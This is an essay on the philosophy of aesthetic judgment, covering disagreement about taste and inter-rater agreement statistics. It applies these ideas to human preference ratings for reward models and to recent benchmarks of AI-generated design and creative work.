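Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* is full of massacres, and Picasso's *Guernica* shows the victims of an air raid. If these works are good, it can't be simply because they are pleasant. Some hedonists reply that we can take pleasure in our own horror, and others that an experience can be worth having without being pleasant. Shelley objects to the second reply because the value of pleasure needs no further explanation, but the value of shock and despair does. Gorodeisky thinks that a disturbing work can merit pleasure partly because it is disturbing, whether or not people feel any. Gorodeisky's reply fits such works best, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of "pleasure" quite far.

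People also call things beautiful without liking them. Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, observes that "It's true but I don't believe it" sounds contradictory, whereas "It's beautiful but I don't like it" doesn't. This counts against Kant's view that a judgment of taste requires pleasure, but not against the schema, because the speaker may not belong to S or may not be in conditions C. Gorodeisky compares the speaker to someone who knows that a person deserves respect but doesn't feel it.

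King's own objection is about works that give us insight or a new way of seeing. Someone might leave a French New Wave film and find that ordinary objects seem full of meaning. Most of the attitudes philosophers have in mind are directed at the thing that has the value, as when we are amused by a joke. But the insight a novel gives us is usually about the world, not the novel.

A fittingness theorist could answer that we appreciate the novel itself because it gives us insight. King compares this to admiring a tyrant because he will hurt us if we don't. The threat makes it useful to admire him without making him admirable. Insight similarly seems to be a benefit we get from appreciating the novel. If so, a fittingness theory couldn't count insight as a merit, which King thinks is absurd.

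The comparison isn't exact, because the tyrant spares only those who admire him, while someone can learn a lot from a novel they never come to appreciate. The insight seems more like a benefit of reading the novel than a reward for admiring it. Still, King is right that gaining an insight is unlike finding something funny. The insight may also come weeks after reading, when a rater has long since made a choice.

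King describes three solutions. We could say that insight is merely a useful side effect of art, or that it adds to a work's artistic value but not to its aesthetic value. King prefers the third, which is to accept that response-dependence explains only some aesthetic qualities. It might explain what makes a landscape sublime, for example, while something else explains what makes a novel insightful.

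### Quality in the work itself

Realists about aesthetic properties locate them in the work. Levinson suggested that many of these properties are higher-order ways of appearing. A painting appears to have certain colours and shapes, and these produce a further appearance, such as balance. In an exchange with Levinson published in 2005, Derek Matravers objected that Levinson couldn't explain why other people's testimony isn't enough for an aesthetic judgment. If balance is in the painting just as its size is, it's unclear why we can't take someone's word for it. The theory also works less well for qualities such as cuteness, which seem to involve a feeling. Levinson tentatively concluded that some aesthetic properties are response-dependent and some aren't.

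Simoniti (2017), in *Aesthetic Properties as Powers*, tries to treat emotional aesthetic properties, such as cuteness, as powers. His main example is Knut, a polar bear cub who lived in Berlin Zoo. On the usual dispositional view, Knut is cute only in the sense that he has features, such as big eyes, to which people would respond with sympathy. Simoniti thinks that Knut has a real power to cause sympathy, and that this power explains people's responses.

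Simoniti argues that the comparison with colour fails because people can perceive aesthetic qualities without feeling anything. He imagines the painter Robert Delaunay excited by the playful light in a Paris church. Over many sittings the excitement comes and goes, but Delaunay keeps seeing the playfulness, because that is what he is painting. A jaded Leonardo scholar may feel less than a tourist in front of the *Mona Lisa* and still see its mysterious quality better. Red things, by contrast, keep looking red for as long as we look at them. The examples are convincing, though a defender of the ordinary schema could say that the scholar is remembering or predicting an effect.

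On Simoniti's theory, a critic who praises a modernist painting has to defend the claim that it has a power over some audience, perhaps only people who know modernist painting well. We can then ask which audience it affects and how strongly. But Kinkade's paintings also have a real power over the people who buy them, and so does a flattering novel over its readers. On this theory, claims about such powers can be true or false, but their truth doesn't determine which audience should matter or whether a work deserves its effect.

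Hanson considers a stronger realism, on which Venice would be beautiful even if nobody enjoyed it and ideal observers wouldn't either. On this view, observers can at best detect beauty, not determine it. Few philosophers accept this about beauty, but many accept the equivalent view about morality, that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Hanson asks what justifies the difference.

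One argument against realism about beauty is that beauty depends on colours and sounds, which may themselves depend on minds. Hanson replies that the wrongness of a cruel remark depends on hurt feelings, and moral realists don't see this as a problem. The remark is wrong because it hurt someone, not because observers disapprove of it. Another argument is that beauty consists in giving pleasure, but Hanson finds that philosophers have mostly assumed this without arguing for it. We can agree that beautiful things usually please us and still deny that this is what makes them beautiful.

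Hanson's argument challenges people who are realists about morality but not about beauty. They could respond by giving up moral realism or by accepting realism about beauty. Someone who was never a moral realist can ignore the argument, and Hanson doesn't claim it shows that beauty is independent of observers. Sedivy adds that a response-dependent property may be real, provided that the object has it, so rejecting Hanson's strong realism doesn't mean that beauty is an illusion.

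### Cutting the flattery and cutting the jokes

A reward model's prediction of what raters would pick estimates a disposition relative to the subjects (S) and conditions (C) behind its ratings. For different subjects or conditions, the company needs new ratings or some reason to think the responses would be the same.

Ratings alone can't establish that a response is merited. Suppose readers choose story A over story B 65% of the time, and A contains passages that flatter the reader's intelligence. A researcher cuts these passages and collects new ratings, and readers now split evenly. A apparently owed its lead to flattery and didn't deserve it. But if the researcher had cut A's jokes instead and readers had again split evenly, hardly anyone would conclude that A's lead was undeserved. The numbers are the same in both experiments, but we interpret them differently because we already believe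 that jokes are a good reason to like a story and flattery isn't.

The researcher could tell the raters about the flattery and ask them to choose again. Many might change their minds, and their new choices might be better to train on. But these choices are also responses given under certain conditions, and the researcher has to decide whether they should count for more than the old ones. A company could train a model to predict which responses people consider merited, but the model would learn people's mistakes about merit too.

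## Whether two people can disagree about taste and both be right

John and Mary are eating from the same pot of chili. John says, "It's tasty," and Mary replies, "No, it isn't." Three things seem true of this conversation:

- Mary denies exactly what John said.
- Neither of them has made a mistake.
- A claim and its denial can't both be true.

At least one of these claims must be rejected or reinterpreted. Philosophers use the term "faultless disagreement" for a dispute in which neither side has made a mistake, and they disagree about whether any exist.

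A realist about taste says that two people can't disagree and both be right. The chili either is tasty or isn't, so either John or Mary is wrong. Hardly anyone believes this about chili, though many more would believe it about a novel. Other philosophers reinterpret what the two said, or what makes it true, to try to show that neither is mistaken.

### Tasty to me

Contextualists think that "tasty" contains a hidden reference to a person, usually the speaker:

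"The chili is tasty", said by a speaker s, is true if and only if the chili tastes good to s.

According to contextualism, when John says the chili is tasty and Mary says it isn't, John has said that it tastes good to John, and Mary has said that it doesn't taste good to Mary. Both remarks are true, but they don't contradict each other. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, rejects contextualism for this reason. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary answers "No, I'm not a doctor", her "No" is bizarre, because nothing she says conflicts with what he said. "No, it isn't tasty" is an ordinary reply, yet contextualism treats the two replies alike.

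Perhaps John and Mary are both talking about a group they belong to. Lasersohn tests this idea with the example of a roller coaster. If a ride is fun for a group only when everyone in it has fun, Mary can refute John's "This is fun!" by pointing out that she isn't enjoying it. But suppose Mary speaks first and says the ride isn't fun, and John replies, "Oh, yes it is!" He would then be denying what Mary knows about her own experience, which he doesn't seem to be doing. If the ride only has to be fun for most of the group, John's reply makes sense, but then he should be able to win the argument by showing Mary a survey, and he obviously can't. Similarly, a reader who found a story dull won't accept its high average rating as proof that it wasn't.

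A contextualist can reply that John and Mary's preferences conflict even though their claims don't, since they may have to decide what to cook tomorrow. This explains why they would argue, but not why one can answer the other with "No". Their preferences conflict just as much when one of them says "I like this chili", yet "No, I don't" is a strange answer to that.

### One claim and many judges

Lasersohn's own solution is that John and Mary are talking about the same claim, but that its truth depends on who is judging. Many philosophers already think that "It's raining" expresses a single claim that is true at some times and false at others. Lasersohn adds a judge to the time:

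"The chili is tasty" is true for a judge j at a time t if and only if the chili tastes good to j at t.

The claim is true for John and false for Mary. Mary contradicts John by denying the same claim he made, yet each of them has said something true relative to their own context. But a claim and its denial can't both be true for the same judge.

However, two people may not disagree even if one denies the same claim that the other makes. If I say at noon that it's raining and you say at midnight that it isn't, we haven't disagreed, because each remark is true or false according to the weather when it was made. If John's remark is true or false only according to John's taste, and Mary's only according to Mary's, it's unclear why they disagree any more than we do.

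John MacFarlane, a philosopher at Berkeley, avoids this problem in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) by making truth depend on the taste of whoever is assessing the remark:

The claim "The chili is tasty", made in one context and assessed from another, is true if and only if the chili tastes good by the standard of taste the assessor has in the second context.

When John assesses both remarks by his own standard, his is true and Mary's is false. Mary gets the opposite result by hers, so each has a reason to say "No" to the other. But nobody can say, from any single standpoint, that both remarks are true. The disagreement is faultless only in the sense that each speaker was entitled to make the remark, because it was true by the speaker's own standard at the time, and most people mean a good deal more than that by "we're both right".

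### Taking it back

MacFarlane and the contextualists make different predictions about people whose tastes change. As a boy, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks were tasty, and he no longer likes them. According to contextualism, the boy was saying that they tasted good to him, which was true, so the adult has nothing to take back. On MacFarlane's theory, the remark is false when he assesses it today, and he has to retract it if someone challenges him. He reports that he would say he had been wrong.

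Kneer tested this example experimentally in *Predicates of Personal Taste*. Participants read that John, aged five, calls fish sticks delicious, but twenty years later no longer likes them. His sister then tells him either that what he said was false or that he is required to take it back. Participants rated their agreement with her from 1 to 7, averaging only 2.24 for "false" and 2.77 for "take back". The results were similar when the speaker was an adult whose taste had changed within a few weeks.

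Kneer then added two comparison cases, one in which the speaker had always liked the thing he praised and one in which he never had. These are the average ratings across stories about fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon:

| The speaker's taste | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then and likes it now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Liked it then but not now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
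| Never liked it | 5.96 | 4.25 |

The ratings for "false" are strong evidence against MacFarlane's account of "delicious". Participants were willing to call a remark about taste false, but only if the speaker hadn't liked the food when he praised it. The ratings for "take back" are harder to interpret, because even when the speaker had never liked the food, participants were neutral about whether he had to retract. Kneer concludes that no rule requires people to retract false assertions, but "required" may just sound too much like an order. It would be worth asking whether John could naturally say, "I was wrong about fish sticks."

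Books may be different. Someone who at fifteen thought a thriller beautifully written, and at forty finds it full of clichés, would naturally say, "I was wrong about that book." It would be odd to say that the book was well written then but isn't now. MacFarlane's theory predicts this, but so does realism. The two theories differ over a reader whose taste gets worse. Suppose she loved *Middlemarch* at twenty, but after years of reading nothing but thrillers she finds it tedious. On MacFarlane's theory, her old praise is false by her present standard. A realist can say that she was right the first time, and most admirers of *Middlemarch* would probably agree.

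### Cheers, and arguments about words

Expressivists think that "The chili is tasty" expresses a feeling, much as "Yum!" does, and is neither true nor false. If John says this and Mary denies it, they clash as fans of opposing teams do. Expressivists don't have to explain how both could have said something true, because on their view neither has. Someone who takes back an old remark about taste is no longer expressing the feeling behind it.

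But people also use these words without expressing approval. "If this story is well written, the magazine will buy it" doesn't praise the story. If we then learn that the story is well written, we can conclude that the magazine will buy it, but only if "well written" means the same thing both times. The philosopher Peter Geach raised this problem for expressivism about moral words. Expressivists have developed replies, but these make the theory much more complicated than the comparison with "Yum!" suggests.

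Another philosopher, Timothy Sundell, thinks that many disputes about taste are really about how to use a word. Imagine two editors who agree that a story has long sentences and rich imagery and is hard to follow. One calls it well written and the other says it isn't. Even if each knows which standard the other is applying, they still have something to argue about, because their magazine buys only well-written stories and whether it buys this one depends on whose standard it adopts. Sundell's idea would also fit raters drawing up a scoring guide. It fits the chili less well, because Mary probably doesn't care how anyone uses the word "tasty".

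### Is "well written" like "tasty"?

Lasersohn deliberately leaves open whether "good" and "beautiful" work the same way as "tasty". "Beautiful" differs from "tasty" in at least one way. Kneer points out that "The salad is delicious but I don't like it" sounds wrong, whereas people do call things beautiful without liking them.

Kölbel, in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, nevertheless gives both words the same kind of rule:

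A person is correct to call an object beautiful if and only if the object is disposed to give that person aesthetic delight under favourable conditions.

This view resembles the theories that compare beauty to colour, except that it relies on each person's own responses instead of a group's. People can still misjudge beauty when they are drunk, depressed or distracted, or when they take a famous critic's word for it. If a painting would never delight you, you are wrong to call it beautiful, even if the critic who recommended it was right to.

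Kölbel argues that there can be experts on taste even if everyone has their own standard, because there are several ways to be a good judge. Some people can reliably predict what will delight them, which is useful to others only if their tastes are similar. Others are good at noticing the features that cause our responses, such as a poem's metre or a painter's technique. Their observations can help anyone, including people who respond to those features quite differently. Still others have taste that people admire and try to acquire. But if many visitors don't love Florence, even though society expects everyone to, copying an admired critic's praise of the city won't make their judgments any more correct.

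This explains why someone might ask an expert which of two vanilla ice creams is better, but nobody would ask whether vanilla is tastier than chocolate. People's responses are more likely to agree when they compare two vanillas. Kölbel thinks beauty only seems more objective than tastiness because we recognise more experts on it, partly as a result of social pressure to have certain tastes.

Like the theories that compare beauty to colour, this one has trouble explaining how taste can improve. A reader who grows sick of a story's clichés after reading two hundred similar ones would probably say she was wrong to like it before. But if favourable conditions only require her to be awake, sober and attentive, she was right both times. Kölbel allows that appreciating some works takes experience, so he could count wide reading as a favourable condition, which would bring him closer to Hume.

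*The Nature of Aesthetic Experiences* (Dorsch, 2000) also defends relativism, but with a useful restriction. Verdicts that seem incompatible can all be correct if the people who reach them are responding, under normal conditions, to the same non-evaluative features of the work. Suppose two raters judge a story, and one misses the sentence revealing that the narrator is dead. They haven't responded to the same features, so their verdicts may not both be correct. A company could point out the sentence and ask both raters to judge again. If they still disagreed, Dorsch would say that no aesthetic standard, such as a description of ideal critics, could show that only one of them was right, whereas Hume would consider which of them had more practice.

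### What people say when asked

Kant thought that people expect everyone to agree with them about beauty, but not about the taste of wine. Some realists have used this as an argument for their view, because people's belief that one side of a dispute about beauty must be wrong is easy to explain if one side really is wrong.

In *Can Folk Aesthetics Ground Aesthetic Realism?* (2012), Cova and Pain tested how people judge disagreements about beauty. They gave thirty people in Paris fifteen short stories about disagreements. In one, two friends hear a nightingale, and one calls its singing beautiful while the other says it definitely isn't. Participants could answer that only one friend was right, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to speak of correctness. They usually said that only one was right when the dispute was factual, such as whether Proust wrote *In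 Search of Lost Time*. They rarely said so about beauty, and their answers there were not significantly different, statistically, from their answers about matters like Brussels sprouts. Thirty other people gave similar answers about ugliness. Another twenty thought of a work they found beautiful and imagined someone disagreeing, and only two said that one side had to be wrong.

Cova and Pain cite an experiment by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley in which 84% of participants said it was just an opinion or attitude that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown. Hume would have expected a different result for two such unequal writers.

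Parisian students might be unusually relativist, so Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, surveyed 2,392 people in 19 countries. They asked each person to describe something they found very beautiful, and then to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that just one of the two was correct, while 41% said both were and 52% said neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness. "Just one" was the least popular answer in every region, ranging from 5% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said both were correct, and in South America 69% said neither was.

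One objection is that "I don't find it beautiful" describes the speaker, so even a realist could say that both people are correct. Cova and colleagues therefore ran two further studies in the United States. The share of people who answered that one side was correct and the other wasn't was 13% when the speaker said "I find this painting very beautiful" and 23.3% when the speaker said "This painting is beautiful", so the wording matters. Only 70.2% gave this answer about whether a distant tower was round, so the question fails to identify some people who surely believe there is a fact. Even a generous correction for this would leave realists about beauty in the minority.

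*Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment* (Andow, 2021) found a larger effect of wording. When 142 people had to choose one of Cova and Pain's four answers, 99% rejected the idea that one side was right. The same people also rated a series of statements, so they could first agree, for example, that an object may look different to different people. Only 69% then disagreed that the object is in reality either beautiful or not, whatever the two people think.

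Andow also asked 61 participants about a man who judges a car ugly, closes his eyes for one second, and then judges it beautiful. 41% agreed that the car is in reality either beautiful or not, and 46% disagreed. Yet 85% accepted that the man could have been wrong before he closed his eyes. This counts against the idea that ordinary people are simple expressivists, who would treat his judgment as an exclamation like "Yum!", which can't be wrong. Andow suggests that people may think the correct answer depends on the exact circumstances of each judgment. They may also have no settled theory, so that different questions bring out different parts of what they think. Bonard found a similar mixture in *De gustibus est disputandum*. Most people accept that there is good and bad taste and that taste can improve, but they split almost evenly over whether taste is subjective.

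### Why a survey can't settle it

People's survey answers about taste may not match how they behave. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues argue in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* that the traditional puzzle was always about this mismatch. People say there is no disputing about taste, but they still dispute about it, defer to critics and dismiss some opinions as absurd. The surveys confirm that people say this but don't test how they behave. Pietroiusti replies in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism* that people who act as if there were a fact of the matter may do so because they consciously believe there is one. He also quotes Nick Zangwill, a leading realist, who writes that in many cases we think an aesthetic judgment and its opposite can't both be true. Pietroiusti seems right that at least one prominent realist was making the claim the surveys test.

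It's also unclear how much the behaviour would show. Cova and Pain compare arguing about art to explaining a pun to friends who missed it. You hope they will laugh once they understand it, but you needn't think those who still don't laugh are mistaken.

The surveys are more relevant to what "beautiful" means than to whether some works are better than others. If everyone used the word to mean "beautiful to me", contextualism would be right about the word, but one novel might still be better than another in a way the word didn't describe. Cova and colleagues accept that they haven't refuted realism, and say only that realists can no longer claim the support of common sense. Realists can't claim a consensus of experts either, since 41% of philosophers in a large survey called aesthetic value objective and 34.5% called it subjective.

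### Raters who split down the middle

A company that fits a single reward function can't tell whether its raters are indifferent between a funny story A and a sad story B or evenly split over which is better. Suppose half of the raters choose A with probability 0.9, and the other half choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is 0.5, so a single function gives the stories equal rewards, with r(A) − r(B) = 0. Fitting a separate function to each half would show the split, because r(A) − r(B) would be ln(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, for the raters who prefer the funny story and ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, for the others.

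The separate functions also predict the picks much better, with an average penalty per pick of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a single function. But the company can fit them only if it knows which rater made each pick. With that information, it could ask each rater about two similar pairs of stories, each with one funny story and one sad one. If the raters are split in this way, a rater's two choices will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent.

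Pooling can also favour a story that is nobody's first choice. Suppose each half gives its favourite story a score of 2.2 and the other story 0, and both halves give a mildly amusing, mildly sad story C a score of 1.5. C then beats A in 33% of comparisons among raters who prefer A and in 82% among raters who prefer B, which averages to about 57%. It beats B equally often. A single reward function therefore ranks C first, and training will push the generator towards stories like C. This could be a sensible compromise if every reader gets the same story, but it's a poor result if the company can vary the story by reader.

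Whether the company should keep two functions depends partly on which theory is right about John and Mary. If realism is right and A is the better story, half of the raters are mistaken, and a separate function for them would preserve their mistake. If contextualism is right, the two halves are answering different questions, and pooling their picks is like asking people all over the world whether it's raining and averaging the replies. If relativism is right, a score means little until we know whose taste it represents.

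Sundell's idea raises the possibility that half of the raters took "better" to mean "more entertaining" and the other half took it to mean "more moving". Before it decides, the company should try telling everyone which meaning it intends and collecting the picks again. If the split disappears, the raters may never have disagreed about the stories.

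## What agreement among judges can and cannot show

Suppose five raters compare a hundred pairs of stories and always pick the same winner. They may have picked the better story each time, or they may all have picked the longer one. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement among raters is a kind of reliability. If these five raters picked by length, their picks are perfectly reliable but valid only to the extent that longer stories are better.

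If every pair of stories has a right answer, disagreement between raters limits the validity of their judgments. When two raters pick different stories, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 40% of pairs, their average accuracy can't be above 80%. High agreement doesn't show that the raters are accurate, because both could be making the same mistakes.

### Two statistics called alpha

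The percentage of pairs on which raters agree is hard to interpret, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each choose the left-hand story about half the time. By chance they would disagree on about 50 of every 100 pairs. If they disagree on only 40, alpha is 1 − 40/50, or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and more disagreement than chance gives a negative number. The raters in this example agree on 60% of pairs, even though their alpha is only 0.2.

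Cronbach's alpha instead estimates how stable a panel's *average* rating is. If the average correlation between two judges' ratings is r, a panel of k judges has an alpha of about kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.2, alpha is 0.56 for five judges and 0.92 for 47, although the judges in the larger panel agree no more closely with one another. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes an experiment by Kaufman, Baer and colleagues in which ten poets and 106 college students rated more than 200 poems. Alpha was 0.94 for the students and 0.83 for the poets, but when the researchers compared groups of equal size, it was only 0.53 for ten students.

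A company can therefore get a very stable average from people who often disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, participants were randomly split into two halves, and the halves' average beauty ratings for a set of images had a correlation of 0.976. The average correlation between two individuals was about 0.40. The averages predict very well how a similar group would rate the images on average, but they are much less reliable for predicting what any one person will like.

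### Experts as the definition of creativity

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the best-known method for getting experts to rate creative work, the consensual assessment technique. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes the procedure. The judges must know the field, whether it is collage or poetry, and must work independently. They receive no training and no criteria for creativity. They compare the works with one another, not with the greatest works in the field, and each judge sees them in a different random order, because a shared order could produce agreement. When a task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and, where appropriate, aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure something different from these qualities.

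Researchers usually want judges' ratings to have a reliability of at least 0.70. Cseh and Jeffries report that when Amabile had three groups rate children's collages, reliability was 0.88 among art teachers and 0.73 among psychologists. Researchers still call this rating technique a "gold standard", for example in *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories*.

The procedure relies on defining a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges don't have to know why they find something creative, provided that they agree. If we take the definition literally, showing that the judges are reliable also shows that their judgments are valid.

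Hennessey and colleagues accept that all judgments of creativity are relative to a time and place. Researchers still have to decide who counts as an appropriate observer, and the evidence on expertise is mixed. Students were poor substitutes for poets, but Cseh and Jeffries report that novices came closer to experts on short stories, and that students' ratings of films correlated highly with critics' ratings, although the critics were harsher. The group that agrees most is not necessarily the most appropriate, since people who counted the words in each poem would agree better than any panel of poets.

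Hennessey and colleagues also object to training judges to agree, because it's then unclear what their agreement means. For example, the professional evaluators described at the start spent eight hours learning a common scoring guide, so their agreement is partly evidence that they learned the guide.

### How much of taste is shared

A person's rating of a painting can differ from other people's because of a lasting difference in taste or because the person was tired that day. To separate these causes, researchers have people rate the same things twice. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and again a week later. Half of the women rated according to their own taste.

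The researchers then divided the variation in the ratings into parts. If everyone rates one painting higher than another, that is shared taste. If one woman rates a painting unusually high on both occasions, that is private taste, and if she does so only once, it counts as error. For the women using their own taste, the results were:

| Source of variation | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 0.46 | 1.18 |
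| Private taste | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Error | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Excluding error, private taste accounted for 74% of taste in paintings (1.34/(1.34 + 0.46)) and 36% of taste in faces. These figures rise to 79% and 44% if we also count some women's tendency to rate everything higher. When the other half of the women tried to rate as people in general would, the private share fell only from 74% to 68% for paintings and from 36% to 27% for faces.

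Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found that people's tastes in faces and landscapes overlap more than their tastes in paintings and buildings. People were about equally consistent with themselves in all four cases, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

These percentages depend on which works and which people a study includes. If Leder and colleagues had added fifty paintings that nearly everyone hates, the shared part would have grown without anyone's taste changing. They chose works that differed widely in appeal, because a set of similar works can exaggerate the role of private taste. Their participants knew little about art, answering about 35% of knowledge questions correctly, so we can't infer from these results how far experts would agree.

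### Designers, sushi and films

Two studies from 2026 measured agreement among professionals. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited two panels of five designers to rank posters, logos and other graphics made by four image generators. The rankings covered nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. Krippendorff's alpha for the rankings of overall preference was about 0.19.

To compare this with other fields, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Random rankings would average 0. The designers averaged between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.14 for people ranking sushi and 0.22 for people rating films. Across all nine criteria, two designers put about 58% of pairs in the same order on average.

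Agreement was highest for typography, at 0.224, and lowest for colour harmony, at 0.103. The typography criterion asked whether the text requested in the prompt was present and correctly spelled. Agreement was only 0.119 on a separate criterion for typographic craft, such as the choice and spacing of fonts. So the designers agreed more about whether an image had followed instructions than about how good it looked.

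Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. Twenty-eight creative professionals made 5,940 pairwise judgments of AI-generated advertisements, brand images, videos, web pages and apps, and also scored the outputs from 1 to 5. They agreed more about how well an output followed its prompt than about its visual appeal. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from −0.13 to 0.77 depending on the model and the stage of the work.

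Some of that variation probably reflects how different the options were. At the first stage of designing web pages, the raters strongly favoured one model's output, and agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. By the last stage, all four models were producing acceptable pages. Agreement had fallen to 0.33, and raters more often explained their choices as personal preference.

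The two studies aren't independent of each other. Contra, a network of freelance creatives, ran the benchmark and worked with the AI company Lica World on TASTE. The benchmark's raters and TASTE's designers came from Contra's network. Both companies stand to gain if clients conclude that AI developers need professional judgment. This is no reason to dismiss the numbers, but it would be good for someone else to replicate them.

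### A right answer or a shared fashion?

Hopkins and colleagues hold that creative work has no ground truth, and that professionals' disagreement reflects real differences in taste rather than measurement error. Their data can't establish this because the raters scored each output only once. Nobody can tell which differences would have remained if the same raters had scored the outputs again a week later.

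Even lasting disagreement among judges wouldn't prove that there is no right answer. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated photographs of strangers twice. For gender, the average correlation between two raters was 0.79, close to the 0.87 between a rater's own two sets of ratings. For dominance, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62. Whether someone tends to dominate other people is presumably a fact about them, but a photograph is poor evidence of it, so raters form stable opinions that conflict.

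The TASTE votes could also come from judges looking for a right answer that is hard to find. The table compares the designers' votes with those of two imaginary five-judge panels. In the first, each judge flips a coin. In the second, every pair has a right answer, and each judge independently finds it 70% of the time.

| Vote | TASTE designers | Coin-flippers | Judges who are right 70% of the time |
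|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 6% | 17% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 63% | 44% |

The designers clearly weren't choosing at random. Their votes look much like those of the judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose majority would be right about 84% of the time. But five designers who each chose the more fashionable image 70% of the time would produce the same pattern of votes, whether or not fashionable images were any better.

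More designers wouldn't settle the matter. If judges make independent mistakes, the majority of a hundred of them will almost always be right. If the same 30% of pairs fool everyone, the judges will agree on every pair and still be wrong about 30% of them, however many judges there are. Designers who learned the same rules at college may share mistakes as well as knowledge. Upbringing can have a similar effect: *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* found that the environment family members share influences how typical a person's taste in abstract images is. (The next section discusses the social causes of agreement.)

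Agreement is better evidence when the judges have little else in common. If designers from different traditions, and people who had never studied design, all preferred the same poster, a rule taught at one college couldn't explain their agreement, though a bias shared by all humans still could.

Zhu and colleagues also used the votes to estimate a ceiling for a model that imitates a single designer. They set it at 74.1%, the average share of pairs on which a designer sided with the panel's majority. This figure is misleading because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority, so even designers choosing at random would score 69%. When each designer is compared with the majority of the other four, with ties counted as half, the designers score about 60% and random choice scores 50%. Their own trained model matched the full panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs. They describe this as well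 short of the ceiling, but another designer might not have done much better.

### Throwing away the contested pairs

Suppose a company has five people pick the better story in each of 1,000 pairs by flipping a coin, without reading the stories. About 625 pairs will split 3–2. If the company discards these as ambiguous, the average person's agreement with the majority rises from 69% to 83%. If it keeps only the unanimous pairs, it will have about 62 with perfect agreement, which it could call ground truth even though the labels are random.

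Real raters agree more often than coin-flippers, but the filter inflates their agreement in the same way. Discarding the 3–2 votes in TASTE would remove nearly half of the pairs and raise the designers' agreement with the majority from 74% to 86%, three points above what coin-flippers would get with the same filter. The company could check whether the remaining labels mean anything by showing the pairs to new raters, who would match the coin-flippers' labels only half the time.

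Discarding contested items can be reasonable. The designers were unanimous nearly three times as often as they would be by chance, so most of their unanimous votes probably reflect a real shared preference, and a reward model may learn more from those pairs. But its accuracy on them doesn't show how well it would do on the pairs the company removed. The removed pairs may matter most, since a company that already has a good writing model needs to choose between good stories.

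Filtering can also change a study's conclusion. For *Relationships among creativity indices* (2022), Ishiguro, Sato and colleagues had 88 Japanese students write haiku and make pictures from cut paper, and recruited five experts to rate each kind of work. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.75 for the pictures and below 0.20 for the haiku. The researchers left the haiku out of the analysis, which was reasonable because the average of such conflicting ratings would mean little. They found that students who did well on a test of generating ideas also produced more creative work, but because of this exclusion, the finding applies only to the pictures.

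A company can get the same effect without a filter by choosing easy pairs. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TasteBench, a test built by the company Chance AI. Three experts judged 250 pairs, including posters, logos and book covers, and were unanimous on 247. The test excludes any pair on which fewer than 60% of experts agree, but this rule could not have removed any pairs, because when three people choose between two options, at least two of them always agree.

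The experts probably agreed almost perfectly because the pairs set good work against obviously bad work. On all 225 pairs that the researchers checked, the experts chose the item that the test's builders had intended to be better. The builders had also put the preferred item first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would score 95.6%. If the experts saw the items in the same order, a habit of choosing the first one could have added to their agreement.

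Wu and colleagues found these problems themselves and randomised the order before testing five AI models. All five still scored 100% on every category except visual work, where they scored between 84% and 91%. The researchers sensibly conclude that the other categories were too easy to measure taste.

### When the judges are models

The judgments of AI models can also agree. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, had six versions of audio models compare K-pop songs by 14 girl groups, and 28 versions of vision models compare the groups' music videos without sound. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for the songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for the videos.

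W depends on the number of judges, so the average correlation between two versions' rankings is easier to compare. It is between −0.04 and 0.31 for the songs and between 0.45 and 0.76 for the videos. The models agreed about videos far more than the designers in TASTE agreed about graphics, although the videos may have differed more in quality.

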